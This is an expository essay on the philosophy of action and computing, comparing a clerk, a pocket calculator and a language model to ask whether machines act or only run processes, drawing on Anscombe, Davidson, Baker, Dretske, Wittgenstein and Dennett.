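# Operations and Actions in Computing: Whether Machines Act or Only Run Processes Described from Outside

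## What separates an operation from an action

Whether computers act or only run processes that people describe from outside is a question for both the philosophy of action and the philosophy of computing. Ordinary speech doesn't settle it, because people say that a calculator adds, a search engine finds a page and a chatbot answers, and they use the same verbs for one another. Most writers on the subject agree that acting differs from merely running a process, but they have no settled names for the two, and they disagree about whether any machine acts.

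Adding 36 and 59 shows why it is hard to separate an operation from an action. A clerk does the sum on paper. Six and nine make fifteen, so she writes down the five and carries the one; three, five and one make nine, which gives her 95. A customer keys the same numbers into a pocket calculator, contacts close, voltages change in a circuit, and the display shows 95. A third person types the sum into a language model, a program whose makers have used a huge amount of text to adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts well how a text continues. The model also produces 95, by internal steps that need not resemble the clerk's. What are the clerk, the calculator and the model each doing?

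"Adding" is a fair answer every time, and it is good enough for a shopkeeper. But suppose the result had been 85 because the clerk forgot to carry. Once she notices, she can recognize this as a mistake in addition because she knew she was adding. A calculator that shows 85 has a broken circuit, but that circuit follows the same physical laws as a working one. The calculator counts as broken because its maker built it to add and the customer bought it for that purpose.

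From here on, an *operation* is a process for which someone other than the system running it decides what the process is and whether it has gone right. An *action* is something an agent does under a description that the agent itself has, and for which it can have a reason. By this test, the clerk's sum is an action and the calculator's looks like an operation. The language model is harder to classify because, unlike the calculator, it can respond when someone asks why it wrote 95, and it will produce a few sentences about carrying the one, much as the clerk would.

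A *program* is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. A *specification* states what a program ought to do, and people use it to judge whether the program is correct. The calculator's specification requires it to show 95 when someone enters 36 + 59. The clerk may have a supervisor and a manual, but she also has her own idea of what she is doing, and most of the philosophy concerns that idea.

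### Anscombe and the man at the pump

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She admitted that this explains little by itself, since anyone who could say what a reason for acting is would already know which "Why?" she meant.

The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a set of extracts, includes several of Anscombe's cases. When someone asks a man why he knocked a cup off a table, he answers that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer gives a cause. Another man, asked why he killed somebody, answers, "He killed my father", which is surely a reason. Both answers mention an earlier event, so the order of events cannot distinguish reasons from causes. A person can also reject the question "Why?" by answering "I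 was not aware I was doing that", but someone who answers "For no particular reason" has accepted that the question made sense.

The reply "I was not aware" matters because a single action has many descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which he knows under one description but not the other. Philosophers therefore say that an action is intentional *under a description*.

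In Anscombe's most famous case, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison and told him so. The people in the house are the party chiefs of a murderous state, and the poisoner has calculated that better men will govern if they die. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, where from one position it looks like a face. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

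Anscombe's method is to keep asking why. He is moving his arm because he is working the pump; he is working the pump because he is supplying the house with water; he is supplying the water because he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer gives a wider description of the same movement, and Anscombe held that the descriptions form an order, in which each one states his intention in doing what the previous one describes. Descriptions of his muscles and his shadow don't belong in the series, since he can truthfully say that he was not aware of them. But being aware of something is not enough to put its description in the series. She also imagined a man who knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, and Anscombe then asked whether people can determine their own intentions merely by saying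 what they are.

The clerk passes this test easily. She can say that she is writing a five because six and nine make fifteen, and that she is adding the figures to total the invoice. If asked why she is making a scratching noise with her pen, she would say she hadn't noticed it. The calculator can't explain why its display shows a five, so the answer has to come from an engineer, who will describe the circuits, or from the customer, who will talk about the bill.

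Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional attributes to it an extra feature present at the time. She held that "intentional" goes with a form of description of events. She contrasted a burning stove with a man paying his gas bill. Anybody can see that the stove is burning, but paying a bill has no particular look and might consist of a walk, a queue and a signature. These steps belong together because of the order of the man's reasons. If she was right, we can't settle whether a machine acts by opening it up to look for an inner ingredient that the clerk has and the calculator lacks.

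### Knowing without looking

The second half of the account concerns how people know what they are doing. Anscombe held that I can say what I am doing "without looking to see". According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, she took this category of knowledge from Wittgenstein, who applied it to how people know the position of their own limbs, and extended it to intention. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, argued that the limb case is a poor guide to the knowledge she had in mind. I can tell that my knee is bent without looking, but my awareness does nothing to make it bent. When I open a window, my knowing that I am opening it is part of what makes the movement an opening of the window rather than an accident with my arm. A computer that registers its own temperature through a sensor has, at best, something comparable to my awareness that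 my knee is bent.

This second kind is called *practical knowledge*, an agent's knowledge of what it is doing that does not come from observing itself. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, gave the example of a teacher who knows what she is going to write on the board before the chalk moves, because she has planned it. Bodily feedback takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, too late to be the source of what she already knows. Newstead also pointed out that people tend to know what they are doing under broad descriptions. For example, they know that they are painting the wall yellow but could not name the muscles they are using.

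Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates the difference in kind. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list. But if the shopper picks up margarine when he meant to buy butter, he has to change what is in the basket, because crossing out "butter" would not correct his mistake. Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, says that the shopper's mistake is in the performance. She also took from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reads this as a claim about formal causes, meaning that the agent's grasp of what she is doing determines which action it is and sets the standard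 for it. Philosophers still dispute whether Anscombe also thought that this knowledge sets the body in motion.

A clerk who finds that she has written 85 instead of 95 corrects the figure. A colleague who had noted that she "writes 95" corrects the note. A calculator's specification is something like a shopping list too, because the device is at fault if the two don't match, but the specification belongs to someone other than the calculator.

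Not everyone accepts that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of action became the standard rival to Anscombe's, described a man pressing hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not know, or even confidently believe, that he is succeeding, but if he is making ten copies, he is surely doing it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders answer that it depends on whether he can try again. If he can check the pile and make more, he knows that he is making ten copies, even though he has not made them yet. If he has only one try, ten good copies look too much like luck to be intentional. The philosopher John Schwenkler gives a harder case. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which ones. His is sound, and he is filling it on purpose and in full control, yet he can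 honestly say only that he thinks he is filling it.

That case seems to break the strict requirement but not a weaker one, which Davidson accepted, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which he does it intentionally. The carbon copier knows that he is making copies, or at least that he is moving his hand. The weaker requirement is enough for the comparison with machines, since the calculator does not seem to know what it is doing under any description.

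Psychologists have raised a different doubt about practical knowledge. Newstead discusses an experiment in which shoppers explained their choice between identical goods by a difference in quality, when the position of the goods had largely determined their choice. She answers that people still have practical knowledge in many ordinary cases, such as when someone means to brush her teeth and does, and that Anscombe was describing an ideal from which actual people depart. But if people often misreport their reasons and still act, a machine's misreport cannot by itself show that the machine does not act.

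### Davidson's version

Davidson used Anscombe's point about descriptions to say which events are actions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He does not alert the burglar intentionally, but alerting the burglar is still something he does, because it is the same bodily movement as flipping the switch, which he does intentionally. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, and its unintended results supply further descriptions of what the agent did.

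The formula gives a usable test for the three adders. What the clerk does is intentional under the description "adding up the invoice", so even wearing down the pencil is something she does. The calculator's showing 95 would have to be intentional on its part under at least one description, and no description is an obvious candidate. People disagree about which descriptions, if any, would qualify for the language model.

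Davidson disagreed with Anscombe about causes. He held that an action is explained by a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, and that this pair must also cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a man named Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut. Larry would also like a cream soda and believes that the barber sells them. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of his going, but he went only for the haircut. Davidson thought that the only thing that could distinguish the pair that explains Larry's going from the other pair is that it caused him to go.

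A follower of Davidson could look inside a machine for states that work as beliefs and desires, and check whether they bring about its output. Finding them would not be enough to show that the machine acts intentionally, as Davidson's own counterexample shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he has not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the kind of causing that intentional action requires. Later theorists have tried, some by requiring that the desire keep guiding the behaviour while it happens.

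### Agents without reasons

In an older and wider use of the word, an agent is anything that makes something happen. Oxygen is an agent in this sense when it rusts iron, and chemists speak of cleaning agents. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, defend this usage against philosophers who think it imprecise. Richard Taylor, one of those philosophers, had argued that acid is not an agent because it is never up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the acid still has the power to dissolve zinc, even though it cannot choose whether to use it, and that using the power is enough for agency. The man who drops the zinc into the acid is another kind of agent, one who can choose what to do and can do so for a reason.

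In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman argued that verbs such as "grind" and "build" do not carry intention in their meaning. "Grind" means the same when a cook grinds meat as when a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, and "build" means the same when Paul builds a shed as when wasps build a nest. When we hear that Paul built a shed, we assume he knew what he was doing, but that is not part of the meaning of "built". Similarly, when we hear that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square, we assume he was wearing clothes, but clothing is not part of the meaning of "walked". Some verbs do carry intention in their meaning, such as "murder", which applies to sharks only metaphorically, although they literally kill.

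If Hyman is right, a calculator is an agent, since it causes its display to change. That doesn't settle whether machines act, because people who deny it accept that machines cause things. They deny that a machine does anything for a reason, under a description of its own. The useful question to take from Hyman, which he doesn't answer, is whether "add" implies intention, as "murder" does, or can apply without it, as "kill" can. He defines action as causing change and sets aside borderline cases such as the mental arithmetic in a tax return, so a clerk who did her sum silently in her head would fall outside his definition too. Anscombe would have disagreed with him about some verbs, since she counted "building a house" among the descriptions that already employ the concept of human action.

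The term *AI agent* has the same ambiguity. It refers to a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change files, websites or other systems. Deleting a file is enough to make it an agent in the wide sense, but calling it an agent does not establish whether it acts in the narrower sense.

### Three questions in one

The contrast between operation and action combines three questions that can have different answers: who sets the standard by which the process counts as correct, whose purpose explains why it takes place, and who knows what is going on without having to look. None of the philosophers above divides the matter this way. This report separates the questions for exposition, so that an answer to one is not mistaken for an answer to all three.

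If the clerk writes 85 for 36 + 59, she has made a mistake because she is adding. The sum is 95 whatever she thinks, but if she had been copying down a telephone extension that ended in 85, the same marks would have been correct. The calculator's maker and customer determine that it is meant to add. It is less clear who determines this for the language model. Its training aimed at predicting text, and a model trained on ledgers full of bad arithmetic might predict very well by putting out 85. The person who typed the sum, though, wanted a total and judges the output by that.

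Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, discusses the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's example of someone who has started a printer and is printing a document while her body is at rest. Ma argues that the person's action continues after she has pressed the button, until the instrument has finished its part. By the same reasoning, the customer is adding up her bill while the calculator runs, and the calculator's operation is part of her action. Ma treats work done through other people separately, and holds that a human proxy shows more agency of her own when she has to work out the means to the end herself. An AI agent that is given only a goal is a machine like the printer, but it works out the steps itself as the proxy does, and much of the dispute is about which comparison to use.

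Knowledge can be present or absent independently of the other two. The man who says he is only doing his job of pumping knows what is in the water, but poisoning is not his purpose. The shopper who gives the wrong explanation of her choice had a purpose but was mistaken about it. A programmer can also write a program that prints "adding" just before each addition. The program prints the word without having observed anything, but few people would call that practical knowledge. The programmer wrote the line, and if the program subtracted instead, the programmer would be the one to notice the mismatch and decide whether to change the word or the calculation.

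## The view that machines operate and only persons act

Those who hold that only persons act consider the program that prints "adding" a fair model of every computer, however fluent its output. In their view, the machine runs a physical process that people give meaning to. Three independent arguments support this position, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the others. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that an agent must be able to think of itself as "I" and that machines cannot. Fred Dretske argued that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein argue that calculating is part of a human practice, and that a device doesn't take part in it merely by producing the right numbers.

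### Baker on the word "I"

Baker (1981) argued in *Why Computers Can't Act* that machines are not agents because they lack an irreducible first-person perspective. She held that an agent must be able to formulate intentions, and that doing so requires such a perspective.

She treated the first premise as a definition. It excludes acid and other agents in the wide sense, but that doesn't affect the argument here. For the second premise she drew on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend is to be disposed to think and endorse thoughts such as "I shall do A". If Jones intends to go home, he thinks of himself as "I" and connects going home with himself, rather than predicting that a certain man will go home. This fits the idea that an agent acts under a description of its own. When the clerk adds up the invoice, she knows "I am adding". She could know that some woman at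 a desk was adding without knowing that she herself was.

Baker defended the word "irreducible" with a story about J. Johnson, a New York multi-millionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he wakes up with no memory of his life. While scraping a living on a sheep farm, he reads about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper. He has believed that J. Johnson is wealthy without believing that he himself is, and later the reverse, so these are different beliefs, although both concern the same man. Swapping the name for a description wouldn't help, because Johnson could fail to realize that the description fitted him, just as Oedipus didn't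 realize that he was the killer of Laius when he ordered a search for the killer.

According to Baker, people who use the first-person "I" also can't mistake somebody else for the person they mean. If Smith complains of heartburn, she may be wrong about the heartburn, since it could be a mild heart attack, but nobody could correct her by telling her that the pain was Ralph's. Likewise, if I say that I am six feet tall, I may be wrong about my height but not about whom I mean.

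Computers can print "I", and the word then refers to the computer, just as "me" on a bottle labelled "Don't drink me" refers to the poison. Baker thought that in such cases "I" is just another name, and that a name can be applied to the wrong thing. She imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q distinguishes the two correctly in third-person answers, but when a question calls for an answer with "I", it answers as if it were R.

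Baker's example can be read another way. A deluded man who announces "I won at Austerlitz" is talking about himself, not Napoleon, and has his own history wrong. Q can likewise be described as a machine that produces false answers about Q. Baker needs Q to take "I" as a word for R, but nothing in the pattern of answers favours her reading over this one. Both descriptions would also fit a language model that had learned from a rival company's chatbot and gave the rival's name when asked which model it was. Baker could reply that there is a fact about whom the deluded man means and no such fact about Q. That may be true, but the example was supposed to establish it.

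She also argued from how we describe machines. We need the phrase "he himself" to say what Johnson believes after the lottery. She claimed that we never need it for a computer, because "Q believes that it is F" amounts to "Q believes that Q is F", or to something else without a first-person element. She compared computers to self-defrosting refrigerators, for which defrosting itself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

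This is harder to maintain for a slightly more complicated machine. A warehouse robot, unit 7, might lose the record of its own number and then receive a bulletin that unit 7 has a failing battery and will be at the charging dock. It would store the bulletin, plan its routes to avoid unit 7 at the dock, and carry on working. If its own voltage sensor later gave a low reading, it would turn towards the dock, while its stored information about unit 7 stayed the same. To predict the robot's behaviour, we have to separate what it has stored about unit 7 from what it registers about itself, which is the same distinction we needed for Johnson's story. Baker could answer that an engineer can describe the whole episode in terms of registers and motors. But a physiologist might hope to describe Johnson's nerves and muscles in the same way, and Baker claimed that we won't *understand* persons without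 first-person beliefs. The robot shows that a system can treat information about itself in a special way without being self-conscious, which matters for what intentions require.

### Programs and training

Baker's boldest claim is that nobody could give a computer a first-person perspective by programming it. As she understood it, a program transforms discrete pieces of information by rules that somebody can state. Following Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, she doubted that anyone could break the world into suitable pieces, because a fact's relevance depends on the situation. She also denied that any rules lead a person from information about himself to the realization that it is about him. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker reasoned that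 if people who already have first-person beliefs have no rule for reaching new ones from such information, there can hardly be a rule for acquiring the capacity to have them.

Training, rather than rules written by engineers, shapes a language model's answers, and nobody specifies in advance what the model will do with the word "I". Berkich (2018) had already objected that Baker's idea of a program was too narrow, though *Machine Intentions* discusses robots and learning programs rather than language models. He compared Baker's idea to a wind-up toy car with a set of notched plastic disks, each of which sends the car along a fixed route chosen by whoever cut the notches. But a machine with sensors picks up facts that no programmer gave it. Other machines learn by trial and error, some programs develop through mutation and selection, and some write programs. It is as if the car could cut new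 notches whenever it met an obstacle. Berkich's real example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control gave them the larger goal of moving from one place to another, and the rovers worked out specific routes by building maps and comparing obstacles and slopes.

Machine learning removes much of Baker's worry about input, since nobody has to draw up a list of facts for a system that learns from text or through a camera. Her other worry is harder to answer, because training a model and running it are both rule-governed processes, and Baker held that the first-person perspective does not result from any such process.

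Baker's evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. She was right that, as the story of Oedipus illustrates, no set of facts about a man obliges him to infer "that's me". But a process other than inference might still produce something that thinks "that's me". Children come to think it, and they can't have deduced it from premises that lacked it. A child's brain presumably obeys physical law at every step of its growth, yet the child develops a first-person perspective. So the fact that every step of training obeys a rule isn't enough to show that training can't produce one.

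A trained model's fluency doesn't prove that it has a first-person perspective either. People with that perspective wrote the text it learned from, so a good predictor would put "I" in the right places whether or not it had acquired the perspective. Baker similarly wrote of the computers of her day that printing "I" is no better evidence of a perspective than printing "pain" is of feeling. She declined to name a sufficient test, because a test stated without first-person language would leave open the gap that Johnson's story exposes. A machine's eloquence therefore can't disprove her view, but she also can't cite a failed test as evidence against machines. Her third premise has to rest on the arguments about error, description and programming.

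Berkich thinks that Baker's second premise is the better target. Davidson's account, in which a desire and a belief cause the action, doesn't mention "I". Someone might object that the belief brings the first person back in, since the agent has to believe that *he himself* will reach his goal by doing this. Berkich answers that the agent need only have a belief that is in fact about himself, and the warehouse robot has at least a crude analogue of that. He adds that a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. The caveman example is not quite fair to Baker, because on her account an intention is a disposition, which the caveman can have without rehearsing a sentence. Relying on Davidson also creates a difficulty for Berkich. Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so anyone applying his theory to a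 robot would first have to show that the robot has some.

Baker herself moved some way in this direction in later work, which Berkich describes, by distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that buries a bone and comes back to dig it up has the rudimentary perspective, because it reasons from its own position but has no concept of itself. Baker counted it as a minimal agent. Persons have the robust perspective, which makes them rational and moral agents. Human children pass from one to the other, and Berkich complains that Baker never explained how. If minimal agents act, then persons aren't the only ones who act, and a machine needs less to count as an agent. The robust perspective still matters for much of what people want to know about machines. A dog doesn't make promises even though it is a minimal agent, and Baker had concluded in 1981 that computers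 can't lie, make promises, ask questions or try to avoid mistakes.

### Dretske on adding by means of a machine

Baker allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, as internal states with a content such as "2 + 2 = 4". Dretske (1986) did not allow even this. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, he distinguished the actions that agents perform with instruments from the operations that the instruments perform. The customer with her bill acts, using the calculator as a carpenter uses a saw. Dretske used "operation" more narrowly than the definition given earlier, under which a calculator's operation can be an addition. He denied that computers perform arithmetic operations at all. In his view, they manipulate electrical impulses to which human beings have assigned numbers, and it is we who add by means of them.

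*Machines and the mental* (Dretske, 1985) had made the case a year earlier. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) explains Dretske's view of meaning with an example about dogs. Suppose a programmer stores in a computer the rule that every dog is an animal. A person's word "dog" is connected with dogs, because seeing one or hearing it bark can bring the word to mind, but the computer's symbol has no such connection. If the programmer replaced "dog" with "g17" throughout, the machine would go through the same steps, though its users would be confused.

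Dretske set two requirements for a state to have meaning for the system that has it. First, some of the system's symbols must be signs of the conditions they stand for, so that their meaning comes from correlations with the world and not from a user's say-so. Second, the symbols must have some relevance for the system that manipulates them. A fuel gauge meets only the first requirement, because its needle tracks the petrol but an empty tank makes no difference to the gauge. A hungry animal that has learned which smell comes before food seems to meet both, since the state that registers the smell sends the animal towards a meal.

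Hauser replies by defending his pocket calculator, Cal. He argues that calculating is thinking, Cal calculates, and therefore Cal thinks. Most people would grant both premises but resist the conclusion, and Hauser says they should accept it. He insists that anyone who disqualifies Cal must apply the same standard to people. If the standard is consciousness, for instance, we can't verify that anyone but ourselves meets it, yet we don't seriously doubt that other people calculate.

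Against Dretske, Hauser first appeals to people with limited senses. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, yet her books are full of words for things that others know by sight and sound. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. If words got their meaning only from direct perceptual links, much of what these people say would mean little to them, which Hauser finds absurd. Numerals are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives a number and numbers don't cause anything. Even if understanding numerals requires being able to count with them, someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count her own breaths, or the number of times she had carried while doing a sum in her head. If that is enough contact with the world, Hauser argues, then the calculator Cal has enough too, since it can count key presses and repetitions of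 a loop.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, points out that a pocket calculator like Cal can't count its key presses. He thinks Cal has a better claim to meaning anyway, because its wiring links the numerals on the buttons and the display with internal states that serve as numbers, and links the "+" key with a procedure for adding. He accepts that Cal thinks in a *minimal* sense, in which one mental ability is enough. He denies that it thinks in a *maximal* sense, which requires roughly the range of abilities that would let a machine pass for a person in conversation. Cal has no theory of arithmetic, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer.

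Hauser considers this a difference in amount and holds that "thinks" has only one sense. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He also rejects the objection that the minimal claim is too weak to be interesting, since Dretske and John Searle deny that calculators calculate at all. Searle holds that computation is relative to an observer.

To test how little a device can do and still calculate, Rapaport considers a machine that only adds, then one that adds only 2 and 3, and then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, a joke he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He is tempted to draw the line between devices that run a program and things that merely have text on them, but he isn't sure. The cardboard example supports Dretske's view. If anybody is working out 2 + 3, it is obviously the person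 who turns the card over, and on Dretske's view a calculator differs from the card only in being more convenient. Another of Rapaport's examples also supports this view. He says that someone who never learned arithmetic but knows which buttons to press does add by pressing them, and could still truthfully say that she doesn't know how to add.

Hauser's reply is that Cal passes if Dretske requires only correlations. This answers the demand for correlations, but it is weaker against the demand for relevance. If Cal's internal tally goes wrong, the clerk has to redo the invoice, but nothing gets worse for Cal. A language model is harder to classify because wrong predictions during training lead to changes in the model. Its internal states therefore exist partly because of what they track in the text, which is a tighter connection than any in Cal's circuits. But engineers chose prediction as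 the target, and once they have stopped adjusting the model, a mistake in a sum leaves its internal numbers unchanged. Dretske's two demands, as stated, don't settle whether the effects of training are relevant to the model or only to the people who wanted good predictions.

Even if Hauser is right that Cal really calculates, it doesn't follow that Cal acts, because Cal might calculate without any intention, as a gizzard grinds. Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state, and he expressly denies claiming that it is an autonomous self. But he reasonably asks those who think calculating takes a wider range of abilities which ones matter, and why. If his laptop ran Cal's procedure exactly, it would be odd to say that the laptop calculated and Cal didn't, merely because the laptop could do other things too. It may be impossible to say which other abilities matter for thinking,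 but we can say which matter for action. The clerk acts under the description "adding up the invoice" because she can see what the total is for, check it and recognize 85 as her own mistake. If she lost those abilities and kept the procedure, she would be much more like Cal.

### The calculating machine that nobody made

Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined one that had come into existence by accident and that gives the product of 25 and 20 when someone presses its knobs by chance or an animal walks over them. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, connects this passage with Wittgenstein's long struggle against the idea that an inner mechanism could explain meaning. Wittgenstein himself commented that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes). People use "25" to count chairs and to charge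 for them, and if they didn't, shuffling numerals would not be mathematics.

The accidental machine could match a factory-made calculator part for part, but nobody wanted it to calculate a product, and nobody would have objected if it had shown 499. The story contains two accidents, the machine's origin and the pressing of its knobs, and the second matters more because it concerns how the machine is used. If a shopkeeper found the machine and began to total bills with it, people would call it a calculator as rightly as any other, and its origin would soon be only a curiosity.

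This view rests on the difference between following a rule and merely according with one. A wallpaper pattern that happens to run 2, 4, 6, 8 accords with the rule "add two". A pupil who has been told to add two does more than that, because she writes 1002 after 1000 and lets the teacher correct her if she writes 1004. As Raleigh reads Wittgenstein, 1002 is correct as part of a practice of counting that has a purpose and in which people accept correction for reasons they can understand, not merely because people generally write it. A study of the pupil's brain, or of a calculator's circuits, can't replace the practice, because we can't tell from it which movements are faulty. Saul Kripke later pressed this difficulty.

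Some of Wittgenstein's followers conclude that "the computer calculates" is only a manner of speaking. *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?*, a 2022 blog post, quotes M. R. Bennett and P. M. S. Hacker, for whom the phrase means that the computer goes through the processes needed to produce the result of a calculation without any calculation taking place. The post then asks what numbers a calculator would be working with if our use of it didn't decide the matter. When someone presses "1 + 2 =" and the display shows 3, perhaps each numeral stands for twice its usual number in the machine, which has added 2 to 4 and got 6. No addition could expose the difference, since a correct sum stays correct when every number in it is doubled. Doubling the numbers in 2 × 3 = 6 gives 4 × 6 = 12, which is false for ordinary multiplication but true if the machine's "×" means "multiply and halve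 the result".

In the post, this is a joke against the idea of hidden numbers in the machine. The post argues against Awais Aftab, who holds that a physical system can embody a mathematical relationship regardless of its place in human lives. Both sides are partly right. Some structure survives every such relabelling, and the device has that structure even if a cat is pressing the keys and nobody is watching. But that structure isn't enough to make the device's state a 3 rather than a 6. When the clerk uses the device, its state is a 3 because she has three chairs to charge for.

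The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Wittgenstein also imagined a person who was otherwise an imbecile but had been trained to read through mathematical proofs, nod at every correct step, and shake his head and stop at every mistake. He called this person a human calculating machine. Having a human body doesn't make his nodding mathematics, and it would be strange if being made of silicon were enough to prevent a machine from doing mathematics.

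### Whether a machine could join the practice

If the accidental machine fails to calculate because it lacks the right surroundings, then calculating requires those surroundings, but the argument doesn't show that no machine could have them.

Some Wittgensteinians would not accept even the possibility. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, explains that the sentence "A machine thinks" seemed nonsensical to Wittgenstein, like asking whether the number 3 had a colour. His objection was not that engineers had yet to build such a machine. Nyiri quotes S. G. Shanker's similar claim that the concept of consciousness cannot apply to a machine. But Nyiri also quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we ascribe such things to living human beings and to what behaves like them, and refers to an early note in which Wittgenstein found it clear that he could imagine a machine that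 behaved, in every detail, like someone in pain. The comparison with the number 3 therefore doesn't support Shanker's claim, because machines can come closer to behaving like people, while a number can't come closer to having a colour. Raleigh, too, thinks that Wittgenstein left room for a machine that would count as thinking, provided its words and its other behaviour were as richly connected as ours are.

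To count as acting, a machine would have to produce signs that have a use outside the calculation, respond to correction, and show a regular connection between its words and its deeds. Wittgenstein imagined a people whose behaviour seems intelligible and who make sounds that seem to be speech, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. Their actions fall into confusion if someone gags them, but he held that the sounds still lack enough regularity for us to call them a language.

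A pocket calculator meets none of these conditions, but a language model that only produces text can meet some. It can redo a sum when a user points out an error, and point out an error in the user's sum. An AI agent can go further. It might total the invoices, compare the total with a budget and hold back a payment. The number then has a use outside mathematics, and the words connect with something other than more words.

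Arithmetic may not be the best test of whether a machine has joined a practice. Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, distinguishes rigid from creative rule-following and holds that only the creative kind requires understanding. Adding two figures by the usual method is rigid, while ordinary conversation is creative, because what counts as going on correctly depends on a shared setting that speakers mostly leave unsaid. Durt thinks this makes conversation an enormous challenge for machines, though he doesn't claim that any intelligent behaviour is in principle beyond them. He also warns that users easily credit a machine with understanding they have supplied themselves. If he is right, how a language model handles an ambiguous request is a better test than whether it can add 36 and 59.

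A defender of the view that only persons act can still object to the word "correction". When the teacher corrects the pupil, the pupil sees that *she* has made a mistake, but when a user types "that's wrong", the model receives more text and produces a different number, which might be just another operation. This objection leads back to Baker, who wrote that the language of convention is already full of the idioms of self-consciousness. If taking part in a practice means seeing oneself as bound by its rules, a machine can't take part without the first-person perspective that Baker said it lacks. On that reading, the Wittgensteinian argument depends on Baker's and has the same difficulty in showing that machines lack this perspective.

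Raleigh takes Wittgenstein to tie meaning to interpretation, so that we may ascribe thoughts and rules to a creature if others can make sense of what it says and does, taken together, as broadly rational. This reading places Wittgenstein close to Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It also makes it hard to exclude machines permanently, because whether people can interpret a machine in this way depends on how it behaves and how much of its behaviour they have seen.

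## The view that calling something an action is an observer's choice

If people can come to interpret a machine as broadly rational by watching enough of its behaviour, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it acts. Daniel Dennett built a theory on this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He held that a thing is such a system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it. The clerk at her invoice and a chess program attacking a bishop would then both be intentional systems for the same reason, which is that ascribing beliefs and desires to them makes their behaviour easier to predict.

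Dennett was writing about the ascription of beliefs and desires, and he warned in a footnote that he wasn't using "intentional" in the narrower sense of what someone intends to do. Getting from beliefs and desires to actions takes another step. Davidson's account supplies most of it, since anyone who explains a move by a desire and a matching belief is giving a reason for it. But Davidson also required the desire and belief to cause the action, and someone who only wants to predict the move doesn't need to check whether they do.

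### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone is playing against a computer and wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, she would use the laws of nature and the condition of every component to trace the current through the machine until it printed a reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless in practice. From the *design stance*, she would find out what each part of the program is for, assume that it works, and follow the instructions. We take this stance towards most gadgets. A traveller sets the alarm clock in a motel room and relies on it to wake her without asking what regulates it. The computer scientist McCarthy (1990) credited this example to Dennett in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*. We can't predict a breakdown from the design stance, so we return to the physical stance and notice, for example,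 that the machine is unplugged.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could predict them better by working out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett called this strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it the *intentional stance*. He thought the choice of stance was pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself, and that one person could switch between stances without inconsistency. Someone who thinks that a computer has no real beliefs is free to refuse the intentional stance, but she will probably lose the game. He also did not care whether we call what we ascribe "beliefs" or "information", since the prediction is the same.

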